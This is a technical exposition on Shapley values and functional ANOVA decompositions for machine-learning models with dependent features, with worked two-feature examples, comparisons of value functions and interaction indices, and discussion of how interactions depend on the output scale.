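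*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a value function for interventions of this kind. A coalition's value is the average prediction after we actively set its features to their values in x and the absent features respond according to the causal relations between the features. This value depends only on the coordinates in the coalition and equals f(x) when all features are present, so the value function is subset-compliant and has its own decomposition.

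Suppose the correlation of 0.3 in the two-feature model arises entirely because x1 influences x2. Setting x1 to 1 then shifts the distribution of X2, so the value of feature 1 alone is the conditional one, 1.9. Setting x2 does not affect X1, so the value of feature 2 alone is the marginal one, −0.7. If x2 influences x1 instead, feature 1 takes its marginal value and feature 2 its conditional value. If a third variable outside the model causes both features, setting one does not affect the other, so both take their marginal values.

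| Source of the correlation | Feature 1 alone | Feature 2 alone | φ_1 | φ_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 influences x2 | 1.9 | −0.7 | 0.45 | −2.15 |
| x2 influences x1 | 1 | −0.616 | −0.042 | −1.658 |
| A third variable influences both | 1 | −0.7 | 0 | −1.7 |

All three rows start from the average prediction of 0.6 and sum to −1.7, but feature 1's attribution is positive in the first row, negative in the second and zero in the third.

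This approach partly answers the complaint about ignored features, because a feature that contributes neither directly nor indirectly receives zero. For f(x1, x2) = x1, feature 2 receives −0.105 at (1, −0.7) if x2 influences x1, and zero in the other two cases. The conditional rule gives feature 2 −0.105 in all three cases because it treats causes and correlates alike.

The drawback is that we have to know the causal relations, and the features' distribution may not determine them. Two jointly normal features with a correlation of 0.3 have the same distribution in all three rows of the table, so no amount of data on x1 and x2 alone would show which row applies.

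## Dependent inputs: components uncorrelated with lower-order effects

With correlated inputs, the conditional rule produces an interaction for the additive model x1 + x2, and the marginal rule can produce main effects that do not average to zero. The generalized functional ANOVA avoids both results. It starts with a constraint on the components rather than a rule for absent features. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) traces the constraint to work by Charles Stone in 1994. In 2007, Giles Hooker turned it into an optimisation problem and named the decomposition.

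### Hierarchical orthogonality

Hooker's problem is to choose one function g_S for each subset S of the features so as to minimise

E[(Σ over all S of g_S(X_S) − f(X))²]

under the constraint that, for every strict subset T of S and every square-integrable function h,

E[g_S(X_S)·h(X_T)] = 0

This constraint, called hierarchical orthogonality, makes the interaction f_12 uncorrelated with every function of x1 alone and every function of x2 alone. T can also be the empty subset, so every component except the constant has mean zero. Any decomposition of f brings the squared error to zero, so the constraint determines which one is selected.

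Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, write the constraint in a form that is easier to use. For every feature j in S,

E[f_S(X_S) | the features in S other than j] = 0

A component must average to zero over each of its own variables X_j when we hold its other variables fixed. If the features are independent, the other variables do not affect the distribution of X_j, and the condition becomes the classical constraint.

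With two features, we can find the main effects by averaging f given one feature at a time. The interaction drops out, which leaves

E[f(X) | X1 = x1] = f_∅ + f_1(x1) + E[f_2(X2) | X1 = x1]

and a matching equation for feature 2. With independent features the last term is zero, so the equation gives f_1 directly. With dependent features we have to solve for both main effects together. The conditional rule ignores the last term, so its main effect for feature 1 also contains whatever part of f_2 one can predict from x1.

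For f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 with correlation ρ, the solution is f_1 = x1 and f_2 = x2, because the left side is (1 + ρ)·x1 and the last term is ρ·x1. The interaction is zero. More generally, the components of any additive model are its own terms, each minus its mean.

These two main effects have a covariance of ρ. If we also required main effects to be uncorrelated, x1 + x2 would have no decomposition. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2025) credits Stone and Hooker with clarifying that full orthogonality is a consequence of independence, not part of the constraint. When features are dependent, two components must be uncorrelated only if the features of one include all the features of the other. The interaction f_12 can be correlated with f_13, or even with f_3.

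### The components of the two-feature model

We return to f(x1, x2) = x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2, with jointly normal inputs that have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The terms x1 and x2 each have mean zero and depend on one feature, so they go into the main effects unchanged, and only the product x1·x2 remains to be decomposed.

Its average is ρ, and its average given X1 = x1 is ρ·x1². The main effects g_1 and g_2 of the product must therefore satisfy

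g_1(x1) + E[g_2(X2) | X1 = x1] = ρ·(x1² − 1)

and the same equation with the features exchanged. The right side suggests trying g_1(x1) = c·(x1² − 1) and g_2(x2) = c·(x2² − 1) for some number c. Given X1 = x1, the other feature has mean ρ·x1 and variance 1 − ρ², so the average of X2² − 1 is

ρ²·x1² + (1 − ρ²) − 1 = ρ²·(x1² − 1)

The equation becomes c + c·ρ² = ρ, which gives c = ρ/(1 + ρ²). The interaction is whatever remains of the product after we subtract its mean and its main effects. Doubling everything and adding x1 and x2 gives the components of f:

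- f_∅ = 2ρ
- f_1(x1) = x1 + 2c·(x1² − 1)
- f_2(x2) = x2 + 2c·(x2² − 1)
- f_12(x1, x2) = 2·x1·x2 − 2ρ − 2c·(x1² + x2² − 2)

For ρ = 0.3, c is about 0.275. At (1, −0.7), the squared term in f_1 is zero, so f_1 = 1. The other main effect is −0.7 + 0.550·(0.49 − 1), or about −0.981, and the interaction is −1.4 − 0.6 + 0.281, or about −1.719. With the constant of 0.6, the components sum to −1.1.

Chastaing and colleagues solve such equations by alternating between the two main effects. We can start with g_2 = 0, solve for g_1, use the result to solve for g_2, and repeat. The coefficient of the squared term is then successively 0.3, 0.273, 0.2754 and 0.2752. The conditional rule uses the first value, 0.3, and the later steps remove the overlap between the two features.

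### Best fit and shares of variance

Because f_12 is uncorrelated with every function of a single feature, f_∅ + f_1 + f_2 is the additive function with the smallest mean squared distance from f. Therefore, no decomposition can have an interaction with a smaller variance than f_12. Here the variance of f_12 is about 3.04, compared with 3.28 for the interaction under the conditional rule and 4.36 under the marginal rule.

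With three or more features, the main effects may not give the best additive fit. Suppose that X1 and X2 are independent and each equals 1 or −1 with probability 1/2, and that X3 equals X1·X2 with probability 0.9 and −X1·X2 otherwise. Hierarchical orthogonality requires f_12 to be orthogonal to functions of x1 alone and of x2 alone, but not to functions of x3. For the model x1·x2, the product itself meets this requirement, so all the main effects are zero. Yet the best additive approximation is 0.8·x3, which explains 64% of the variance.

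Since main effects can be correlated, the variances of the components may not add up to the variance of f. In the two-feature model, each main effect has a variance of about 1.61, and their covariance is about 0.35. Chastaing and colleagues therefore add to each component's variance its covariances with the other components. This gives each main effect about 28% of the total variance of 6.96 and the interaction about 44%.

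These shares always sum to one, but they can be negative. For x1 + 0.2·x2 with a correlation of −0.5, the term 0.2·x2 has a variance of 0.04 and a covariance of −0.1 with x1, so feature 2 contributes −0.06. Owen and Prieur object to this kind of negative importance. *Generalized Sobol sensitivity indices for dependent variables* (2013) also warns that splitting an index into its parts can affect the conclusions.

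The interaction is easy to get wrong. In their preprint, Chastaing and colleagues overstate its exact value when they test their method on the similar model x1 + x2 + x1·x2, with inputs from a mixture of normal distributions. They treat the product minus its mean as the exact interaction, which gives it 22% of the variance. Under their distribution the product has a covariance of 0.288 with X1², so the product minus its mean is not hierarchically orthogonal. Subtracting the best-fitting multiple of X1² + X2² lowers the share to about 17%, and the true share can't be higher than that. Their method's estimate, 17%, is therefore probably closer to the truth than 22%, although they attribute the difference to estimation error.

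### When the decomposition exists and is unique

Suppose that X2 always equals X1. Then f_12 depends only on x1, and it must be uncorrelated with every function of x1, including itself, so it is zero. But nothing determines how to divide f between the main effects. For example, the main effects of the model x1 + x2 can be (1 + t)·x1 and (1 − t)·x2 for any number t, because they sum to the model's output whenever x1 = x2. At x1 = x2 = 1, feature 1 can receive any attribution, and feature 2 receives 2 minus that number.

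A weaker dependence between the features can cause the same problem. If two features always have the same sign, we can add sign(x1) to one main effect and subtract sign(x2) from the other without changing the sum. The assumptions of a uniqueness theorem have to rule out such cancellations.

Stone's setting, which Ferrere and colleagues also use for continuous inputs, requires a joint density p on a box such as [−1, 1]^d, with 0 < c1 ≤ p(x) ≤ c2 everywhere in the box. This excludes categorical features, unbounded features, features whose density falls to zero at the edge of the box, and any region of impossible combinations inside the box. The normal inputs in our example do not qualify, even when they are uncorrelated.

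Chastaing and colleagues allow unbounded and categorical inputs. They require the distribution to have a density with respect to a product of measures, one for each feature. There must also be a number M above 0 such that, for every way of dividing the features into two groups, the joint density is at least M times the product of the two groups' densities. For two continuous features, this means the population is a mixture of two parts. The features are independent in one part, which makes up a share M of the population, and can have any dependence in the other, as long as each feature has the same distribution in both parts.

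The condition limits how much the components can cancel each other. Chastaing and colleagues prove that the mean square of a sum of k components is at least δ^(k−1) times the sum of their mean squares, where δ = 1 − √(1 − M). If the components sum to zero, each must be zero, so the decomposition is unique. The same inequality implies that f has a closest approximation among sums of lower-order components. The difference between f and this approximation is the component for the full set of features.

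Correlated normal inputs fail this condition too. With ρ = 0.3, the joint density at (3, −3) is only about 2% of the product of the individual densities, and further out the ratio approaches zero.

Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, replace the bound on the density with two assumptions that are less restrictive than independence:

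- Non-perfect functional dependence: any information that two sets of features both determine must come from the features they share. This rules out X2 = X1, features that always have the same sign, and any feature that is an exact function of the others.
- Non-degenerate stochastic dependence: a matrix with one row and one column for each subset of features must be positive definite. Its diagonal entries are 1. Each of the others is minus the highest correlation between functions of two subsets, leaving out functions that both subsets can express.

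For two features, the assumptions together require the highest correlation between any function of x1 and any function of x2 to be below 1. For jointly normal features, this maximum is |ρ|, by a classical result, so our example meets the condition.

| Two features | Bounded density on a box | Chastaing and colleagues | Il Idrissi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, correlation 0.3 | No | No | Yes |
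| Normal, half the population with correlation 0.3 and half with 0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Binary, all four combinations possible | No | Yes | Yes |
| Binary, only (1, 1) impossible | No | No | Yes |
| X2 = X1 | No | No | No |

Sea turtles are an example of two binary features with one impossible combination, because no turtle is both male and bearing eggs. That leaves three kinds of turtle, so three numbers describe any function of the two features. A constant and two main effects are enough, so the interaction is zero.

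With three or more features, the assumptions of Il Idrissi and colleagues can exclude distributions that Chastaing and colleagues allow. For example, three binary features with pairwise correlations of at least 0.5 violate the assumption that the matrix is positive definite, even if every combination of values is possible.

### Explicit component spaces

These theorems show that the components exist but don't provide a general formula for them. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) still calls computing the decomposition "a difficult and open problem". Ferrere and colleagues recently described which functions can serve as components, which turns the task into finding coefficients.

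Binary features are the simplest case. The 2025 paper defines, for each subset S,

ψ_S(x) = (−1)^(number of features in S that equal 1) / (2^|S| · p_S(x_S))

where p_S(x_S) is the probability of the values x_S. Every component f_S is a number times ψ_S. To see why this works, average ψ_12 over x2 with x1 fixed. Each value of x2 has the weight p_12(x1, x2)/p_1(x1), and p_12 cancels against the denominator of ψ_12. This leaves a plus and a minus of equal size, which sum to zero.

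Take the earlier tree example, where f is 1 if both features are 1 and 0 otherwise. The combinations (0, 0) and (1, 1) each have probability 0.4, and the other two have 0.1 each. Then ψ_1 is 1 for x1 = 0 and −1 for x1 = 1, and ψ_2 works the same way. The function ψ_12 is 0.625 when the features agree and −2.5 when they differ. Matching f at all four combinations gives

f = 0.4 − 0.25·ψ_1 − 0.25·ψ_2 + 0.16·ψ_12

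At (1, 1), the constant is 0.4, the main effects are 0.25 each and the interaction is 0.1, which sum to 1.

*Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) extends this to features with any number of categories. Each function compares one category of every feature in S with that feature's last category. The numerator has one factor per feature in S, equal to 1 for the chosen category, −1 for the last one and 0 for the rest. The denominator is again p_S(x_S). There are as many functions as combinations of categories. The functions have a closed form, but finding their coefficients requires solving a system of linear equations with one unknown per combination.

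The cancellation requires every combination of feature values to have positive probability, although the paper presents the result as valid for any dependence, including impossible combinations. With two binary features and (1, 1) impossible, the interaction function averages to 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 instead of zero, so it violates the orthogonality constraint even for the constant term. In this example, the paper drops the interaction and keeps the main effects, which gives the right decomposition even though the general formula does not hold.

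For continuous inputs with a bounded density on [−1, 1]^d, Ferrere and colleagues replace the plus and minus signs with Legendre polynomials, all of which integrate to zero over [−1, 1] except the constant one. Each function for S is a product of nonconstant Legendre polynomials, one for each feature in S, divided by the joint density p_S. The density cancels in the average as before, so a function f_S qualifies as a component exactly when f_S·p_S is a classical ANOVA component for independent, uniform inputs.

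Ferrere and colleagues prove that these functions form a Riesz basis. Every square-integrable f has exactly one expansion in them, and the mean square of f lies between two fixed positive multiples of the sum of the squared coefficients. Small changes in f therefore cause only small changes in the coefficients, though how small depends on the density's bounds.

The proof starts with the classical components u_S of an arbitrary function under uniform inputs and replaces each with u_S/p_S. Dividing by p_S introduces no new variables, so the result can affect only the components for S and its subsets. This gives a triangular system that we can solve from the largest subset down. The bounds on p ensure that each step has a solution. In the paper's main theorem, which builds on this basis, each component f_S is the part of f's expansion that uses the functions for S.

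### Shapley values from the components

Both 2026 papers define Shapley values by applying the equal-split formula to these components. The corresponding value function, v(x, S), is the sum of the components whose inputs all lie in S. Here the decomposition defines the value function, whereas the baseline, marginal and conditional rules start with a value function and derive the components from it.

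At (1, −0.7), the value of feature 1 alone is 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 under the generalized ANOVA and 1.9 under the conditional rule. The 0.3 difference is the average of f_2(X2) given X1 = 1, which the conditional rule includes in feature 1's value and the generalized ANOVA attributes to feature 2.

In the generalized ANOVA game, v(x, S) is not in general an expected prediction. When x1 = −0.5, the terms with x2 cancel, and the two-feature model returns −0.5 for every x2. Any average over x2 is therefore −0.5, including those used by the marginal and conditional rules. The generalized ANOVA gives −0.5 + 0.6 + 0.550·(0.25 − 1), or about −0.313. Someone who wants v(x, {1}) to be the prediction based on feature 1 alone can't use this game.

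A feature that f ignores always receives zero attribution, even when the inputs are correlated. For example, if f(x1, x2) = x1, feature 2 receives zero. This is because if f uses only the features in T, we can decompose it with those features alone, and by uniqueness this is also its decomposition among all the features. The decomposition also depends only on f's values at inputs that can occur, since changing f on a set of probability zero does not change the components.

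No rule can have both properties when X2 = X1, but the conditions for uniqueness exclude this case. Under these conditions, a function of x1 alone can equal a function of x2 alone on all possible inputs only if both functions are constant.

The conflict returns as instability when the features are almost equal. With a correlation of 0.99, the models x1 and x2 have a mean squared difference of only 0.02, but all of the attribution goes to feature 1 for the first model and to feature 2 for the second. The model 10·x1 − 9·x2 still receives attributions of 10 and −9 at (1, 1), as under the marginal rule, although its variance is only 2.8. The objection to large, opposing attributions for highly correlated features therefore also applies here.

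For the two-feature model with jointly normal inputs, the attributions to feature 1 are

- Baseline at (0, 0): x1 + x1·x2
- Marginal: x1 + x1·x2 − ρ
- Generalized ANOVA: x1 + x1·x2 − ρ + c·(x1² − x2²)
- Conditional: x1 + x1·x2 − ρ + ρ·(x1² − x2²) + (ρ/2)·(x1 − x2)

The generalized ANOVA leaves out the conditional rule's last term, which comes from the additive part of f, and uses c in place of ρ for the squared terms. Its attribution at (1, −0.7) is between the marginal and conditional ones, but this does not hold at every point. At (1, −1.5), the marginal and conditional attributions to feature 1 are both −0.8, while the generalized ANOVA gives about −1.144.

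The table compares the four decompositions at (1, −0.7) with ρ = 0.3:

| | Baseline at (0, 0) | Marginal | Conditional | Generalized ANOVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of feature 1 alone | 1 | 1 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Value of feature 2 alone | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.616 | −0.381 |
| Constant f_∅ | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Main effect f_1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Main effect f_2 | −0.7 | −1.3 | −1.216 | −0.981 |
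| Interaction f_12 | −1.4 | −0.8 | −1.784 | −1.719 |
| Attribution φ_1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.408 | 0.140 |
| Attribution φ_2 | −1.4 | −1.7 | −2.108 | −1.840 |

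## What the attributions keep and lose of the components

At a given input, each of these decompositions has 2^d − 1 component values besides the constant. Splitting each value equally among the features in its component gives d attributions. With ten features, 1,023 component values become ten attributions. The attributions are linear in the component values, and main effects alone can produce any list of ten attributions. So there is a 1,013-dimensional space (1,023 − 10) of changes to the component values that leave the attributions at that input unchanged.

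With two features, this space has one dimension: we can add any number t to the interaction and subtract t/2 from each main effect without changing the attributions. In the two-feature model with the baseline at zero, the main effects at (1, −0.7) are 1 and −0.7, and the interaction is −1.4. With t = 1.4, the main effects become 0.3 and −1.4, and the interaction becomes 0. The attributions are 0.3 and −1.4 in both cases. Bordt and von Luxburg point out that we therefore can't tell from the attributions at one input whether they come from main effects or from interactions.

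An attribution of zero is just as ambiguous. In the two-feature model, a main effect can cancel half of an interaction, and interactions can also cancel each other. Take

g(x1, x2, x3) = 2·x1·x2 − 3·x1·x2·x3

with independent features of mean 0. At (1, 1, 1) the components are 2 for the pair and −3 for all three. Features 1 and 2 each receive 2/2 − 3/3 = 0, and feature 3 receives −1, which is the whole prediction. Yet the output falls by one for each unit increase in x1, and feature 3 has an effect only in combination with the other two.

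Attributions at many inputs contain more information than an attribution at one input. If the features are independent, averaging φ_1 over all inputs with the same x1 removes the interactions and leaves the main effect f_1(x1). In the two-feature model, φ_1 = x1 + x1·x2, so at x1 = 1 the attributions are 1 + x2 and vary around the main effect of 1. A plot of φ_1 against x1 shows this variation as vertical scatter. Under the marginal rule, scatter is a sign of interactions but does not identify the other features involved. Under the conditional rule, correlated features can produce scatter even for an additive model.

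### Three summaries of a feature

The equal split is one of three ways in which Fumagalli and colleagues condense the components that contain a feature i:

- The main effect alone, v(x, {i}) − v(x, ∅), which they call the pure effect.
- The equal split, or Shapley value, which they call the partial effect.
- The sum of all components that contain i, which they call the full effect. It equals f(x) minus the value of the coalition of all the other features.

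For feature 1 of the two-feature model at (1, −0.7), with a correlation of 0.3, the components found earlier give:

| | Baseline at (0, 0) | Marginal | Conditional | Generalized ANOVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect | 1 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Equal split | 0.3 | 0 | 0.408 | 0.140 |
| Sum of all components | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.484 | −0.719 |

Under every rule, the main effect is positive and the sum of all components is negative. With two features, the equal split is always halfway between the main effect and the full effect, but with three or more it can lie outside their range. For example, if we change the coefficient −3 in g to −2, feature 1 has a main effect of 0 and a full effect of 2 − 2 = 0, but an attribution of 2/2 − 2/3 = 1/3.

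Only the equal split always adds up to the prediction minus the reference value, because main effects leave out the interactions and full effects count them more than once, as with the Sobol' indices. But main and full effects give information that the equal split does not. Under the marginal rule, a partial dependence plot shows a feature's main effect plus a constant. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, which varies the feature while holding the others at one person's values, shows its full effect plus a constant.

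The full effect also avoids one objection to the conditional rule, because it is zero for any feature that f ignores. When we know all the other features, learning the ignored one does not change the expected output. In the earlier example with four highly correlated features, the ignored feature x4 has a full effect of 0, despite its large main effect and attribution. But the features in the formula also get small full effects, because the remaining features predict most of what they contribute.

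Fumagalli and colleagues also applied the three summaries to a language model that rates the sentiment of film reviews from −1 to 1. It gave the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" a score of about 0.81, compared with a reference value of about 0.54. The word "but" had a negative main effect and a positive attribution. Its interactions with "bad" and "enjoyable" were strongly positive, which makes sense because "but" signals a reversal. Someone who saw only the attribution might conclude that "but" is positive on its own.

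### Regions where the summaries agree

If every interaction that contains a feature is zero, the feature's three summaries are equal. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) proves that the difference between any two of them is a weighted sum of these interactions. To find regions of the input space where the interactions are small, its algorithm splits the data as a decision tree does, but chooses each split to reduce the differences between the summaries. It computes all averages separately within each region.

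One example in the literature is the model 3·x1·x2 + x3 + 2·x4, where x2 is 1 or −1 with equal probability and x1 has mean 0. Under the marginal rule, feature 1 has a main effect of 0 and a full effect of 3·x1·x2. Splitting the data on x2 removes the interaction, so feature 1's main effect, Shapley value and full effect are all equal within each part. They are 3·x1 where x2 = 1 and −3·x1 where x2 = −1.

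For a model of hourly bicycle rentals in 2011 and 2012, the algorithm split on whether the day was a working day, and on the hour. Rentals peak in the rush hours on working days and in the afternoon on other days. Herbinger and colleagues measured how much of the original disagreement between main and full effects remained as they allowed more levels of splitting:

| Model | One level | Two levels | Three levels |
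|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| Neural network | 26% | 10% | 3% |
| Random forest | 30% | 11% | 4% |

Splitting can also make different value functions agree more closely, because features may be almost independent within a region. After three levels of splits, 11% to 16% of the disagreement between marginal and conditional main effects remained.

Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that the method works best when effects change abruptly, but the interaction 2·x1·x2 in the two-feature model changes smoothly. With independent, normal features, splitting at x2 = 0 leaves 36% of the interaction's variance within the regions, and also splitting at x1 = 0 leaves 13%. More splits reduce this share further but never to zero.

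Splitting also changes the comparison that the attributions describe. At (1, −0.7), with independent features, feature 1 has a main effect of 1 and an attribution of 0.3 relative to the whole population. Relative only to inputs where x2 is negative, the main effect is about −0.60 and the attribution is about −0.50, so the two are now close. The full effect is −0.4 in both cases.

### Interactions up to a chosen order

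Another way to lose less is to report interactions separately up to some order n, as Bordt and von Luxburg's n-Shapley values do. These are the ordinary Shapley values at n = 1 and the full decomposition when n equals the number of features. With ten features, n = 2 gives 55 numbers and n = 3 gives 175.

They build on the Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens introduced in 1999. The index treats a set S of features as a single player and divides each larger component equally between that player and the other features involved:

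Δ_S(x) = Σ over all K outside S of f_(S ∪ K)(x) / (1 + |K|)

Here K may be empty, so S keeps all of its own component. For a single feature, the formula gives the Shapley value. The Shapley values already sum to the prediction minus the reference value, so adding the indices of pairs would count interactions more than once. The 2-Shapley values correct for this by subtracting half of each pair's index from each of its features:

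Φ²_i(x) = φ_i(x) − ½ · Σ over all j ≠ i of Δ_ij(x)

In the two-feature model with the baseline at zero, this gives feature 1 a main effect of 0.3 − (−1.4)/2 = 1. Higher orders use similar corrections, weighted by the Bernoulli numbers (1, −1/2, 1/6, 0, −1/30, …).

If the model has interactions above order n, their values still have to go somewhere. Two other indices distribute them differently. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, keep every component below order n unchanged and divide each component above order n equally among its subsets of size n. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, choose the values that best approximate the game. The sum of the values inside each coalition should be as close as possible to what the coalition is worth, under a weighted squared error. Here is what happens to a component with three or four features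 when n = 2:

| | Three-way: each feature | Three-way: each pair | Four-way: each feature | Four-way: each pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-Shapley | −1/6 | 1/2 | −1/4 | 1/3 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | −1/5 | 3/10 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 |

In every row, the shares of a component sum to 1. In Bordt and von Luxburg's general formula for the weights, the binomial coefficient in C_(n,m) should be "m choose k" instead of "n choose k", as their definition implies. The printed formula gives 1/12 instead of −1/6 for the three-way component, and the shares would then sum to 1.75.

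Suppose a model's only component at x is a three-way interaction with value 6. Shapley-Taylor gives each feature 0 and each pair 2, while the other two indices give each feature −1 and each pair 3. The negative values look like main effects, although the model has none. To prevent this, Dhamdhere and colleagues added an axiom that keeps higher-order interactions from affecting the lower-order terms.

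Tsai and colleagues object that this favours the highest reported order at the expense of the lower ones. Their index, Faith-Shap, approximates the game better than Shapley-Taylor does. In the example, each single feature and each pair has a value of 0. Faith-Shap predicts −1 for each feature and −1 − 1 + 3 = 1 for each pair, a total squared error of 6. Shapley-Taylor predicts 0 for each feature and 2 for each pair, a total squared error of 12. Which index is preferable depends on whether we want the components themselves or a short formula that predicts the output when features are absent.

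Tsai and colleagues note that linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and efficiency determine a unique attribution for single features but not for interactions, so each interaction index needs a further requirement. *SHAP-IQ* (2023) emphasises that the values can also change with the maximum order, n. If we set n = 3 in the example, all three indices give 6 to the three-way interaction and 0 to everything else, so a pair's value of 2 or 3 at n = 2 is not a fixed property of the pair.

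### Which models the indices recover

No such distribution is necessary if the model has no interactions above order n. A generalized additive model (GAM) of order n is a model that we can write as a sum of components with at most n variables each. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that for such a model, the n-Shapley, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap values of order n are all equal to the components of the chosen value function. The theorem holds in two cases:

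- The value function is marginal, whatever the dependence between the features.
- The value function is conditional and the features are independent.

All three indices equal f_S plus a weighted sum of components with more than n features, so it is enough to show that these larger components are zero. Suppose the model is a sum of terms g_T with at most n variables each, and U is a set of more than n features. For each term, U contains some feature i that is not in T. Adding i to a coalition does not change the average of g_T, so in the alternating sum for f_U, the coalitions with i cancel those without it.

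The cancellation fails for the conditional rule when features are dependent, because feature i can carry information about the features in T. This is why the additive model x1 + x2 had an interaction under that rule. The cancellation holds for the baseline rule, as it does for the marginal rule.

For n = 1, the theorem implies that marginal SHAP values are exactly the curves of an additive model, each shifted to have mean zero. The curves can have any shape. R-bloggers' *SHAP Values of Additive Models* checks this in code for three features with correlations of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.58. In a linear regression with polynomial terms, the binary third feature's two SHAP values differed by 0.682815, exactly its coefficient. For boosted trees with a single split each, TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and permutation SHAP all gave the same values. These models are additive because each tree uses only one feature.

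Bordt and von Luxburg ran a similar test on a GAM trained on California census data to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes. They used KernelSHAP, which approximates marginal Shapley values, with its default settings. For a feature that encodes where the person works, the SHAP values lay almost exactly on the GAM's curve, even though that curve has many abrupt steps.

For n = 2 or more, the indices recover the components of the value function, which may differ from the terms the modeller wrote down. The two-feature model is a GAM of order 2, but when the features have a correlation of 0.3, its 2-Shapley value for feature 1 under the marginal rule is x1 − 0.6 rather than x1.

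Reporting pairwise interactions can help even if the model is not a GAM of order 2. Langbein and colleagues explained a boosted-tree model that predicts survival in patients with an eye cancer. When they added pairwise interactions to the explanation, each feature's attributions varied less among patients with similar values of that feature.

### How much interaction trained models contain

To compare models, Bordt and von Luxburg define an average degree of interaction. It is the average number of features in a component, weighted by the component's absolute value:

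E[Σ over all S of |S|·|f_S(X_S)|] / E[Σ over all S of |f_S(X_S)|]

If we leave out the constant, an additive model has a degree of 1. The two-feature model with independent, normal features has a degree of about 1.44.

They computed this measure under the marginal rule for four kinds of classifier: a GAM without interactions, gradient-boosted trees, a random forest and a k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts from the most similar training examples. The four data sets covered commuting time, income, credit risk and types of iris. On the larger data sets, at least one model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate than the GAM. But models with more interaction were not consistently more accurate. The nearest-neighbour classifier had a very high degree of interaction and tended to be less accurate than the GAM.

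A high degree means only that a short list of additive terms would describe the model poorly. The model may still be easy to explain in another way. Bordt and von Luxburg note, for example, that we can explain a nearest-neighbour prediction by showing the neighbours.

The components are difficult to estimate. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with a checkerboard function, which returns 0 or 1 depending on the colour of the cell that contains the input. The function uses k of ten independent features, and its only component apart from the constant is the interaction of all k. They estimated the full decomposition using 100 to 1,000,000 samples for each value of the game.

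With k = 3, small samples produced spurious lower-order effects, but these disappeared as the samples grew, and the estimates became precise. With k = 7, the interaction could be detected reliably, but estimating it precisely would have required too many samples to be practical. A seven-way component is an alternating sum of 128 values, compared with 8 for a three-way component, and almost all of these values have sampling errors.

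The same problem appeared for a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the commuting data. The largest main effect for one person was 0.236 with 500 samples, 0.248 with 5,000 and 0.251 with all 133,549 observations. But 500 samples produced spurious interactions among four and five features, and many of the small higher-order components were still imprecise with 5,000.

### Interactions depend on the output scale

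A model can be additive on one scale and have interactions on another. Many classifiers compute a score s and convert it to a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The score is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Suppose that a lender's model has the score

s = −4 + 2·x1 + 2·x2

where x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1 and indicate two risk factors. For an applicant with both, the baseline rule with reference point (0, 0) gives:

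| | Log-odds | Probability of default |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | −4 | 0.018 |
| Main effect of feature 1 | 2 | 0.101 |
| Main effect of feature 2 | 2 | 0.101 |
| Interaction | 0 | 0.280 |
| Prediction | 0 | 0.500 |

On the probability scale, the interaction accounts for more than half of the rise from 0.018 to 0.5. Feature 1's attribution is 0.241 for this applicant but 0.101 for one who has only the first risk factor. In log-odds, it is 2 for both applicants. The recovery theorem therefore applies to the score but not to the probability. Bordt and von Luxburg explained their GAM's decision function, which is the score before conversion to a probability. If they had explained its probabilities, the SHAP values would not have followed a single curve.

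Langbein and colleagues study the same effect in survival models. The Cox model, a standard choice in medicine, makes the logarithm of the hazard a weighted sum of the features plus a term that depends only on time, so the hazard is a product of one factor for each feature and one for time. They prove that when the features are independent, the functional ANOVA decompositions of the hazard and the survival probability both contain interactions, even though the log-hazard has none.

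These interactions can be nearly as large as main effects. In one of their simulations, the log-hazard has coefficients of 0.4, −0.8 and −0.6 for three independent standard normal features, and the baseline hazard is 0.03. For the prediction they explain, at (−1.265, 2.416, −0.644), the hazard under the exact feature distribution has a main effect of about −0.024 for feature 1 and an interaction of about 0.021 between features 1 and 2. The interaction nearly cancels the main effect, although the formula for the log-hazard contains no product of features.

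The theorem covers models whose features multiply the hazard, but Langbein and colleagues also found scale-dependent interactions in a neural network without this structure. The network predicts breast cancer survival from tissue images and clinical data. For one patient, the researchers explained the probability of surviving to 4.24 years and the probability of dying at that time. The interactions in the two explanations partly differed, especially those among the image features.

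Langbein and colleagues regard the log-hazard as the scale that shows the model's true interaction structure, without artifacts of the transformation. That is reasonable for checking what a model has learned, if its features act on the log-hazard. But a patient may ask how many percentage points a treatment would add to the chance of surviving five years. That is a question about probability, and the answer depends on the patient's other risk factors, even in a Cox model without product terms.

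## Computing Shapley values from the components

The Shapley formula uses the value of every coalition, and the number of coalitions doubles with each additional feature, reaching 1,048,576 with 20 features. If we already have the components of the chosen value function, we can compute a feature's Shapley value by adding up the components that contain it, each divided by the number of features in that component. A model with 20 features and no interactions above order 2 has at most 210 components besides the constant, and each feature appears in at most 20 of them.

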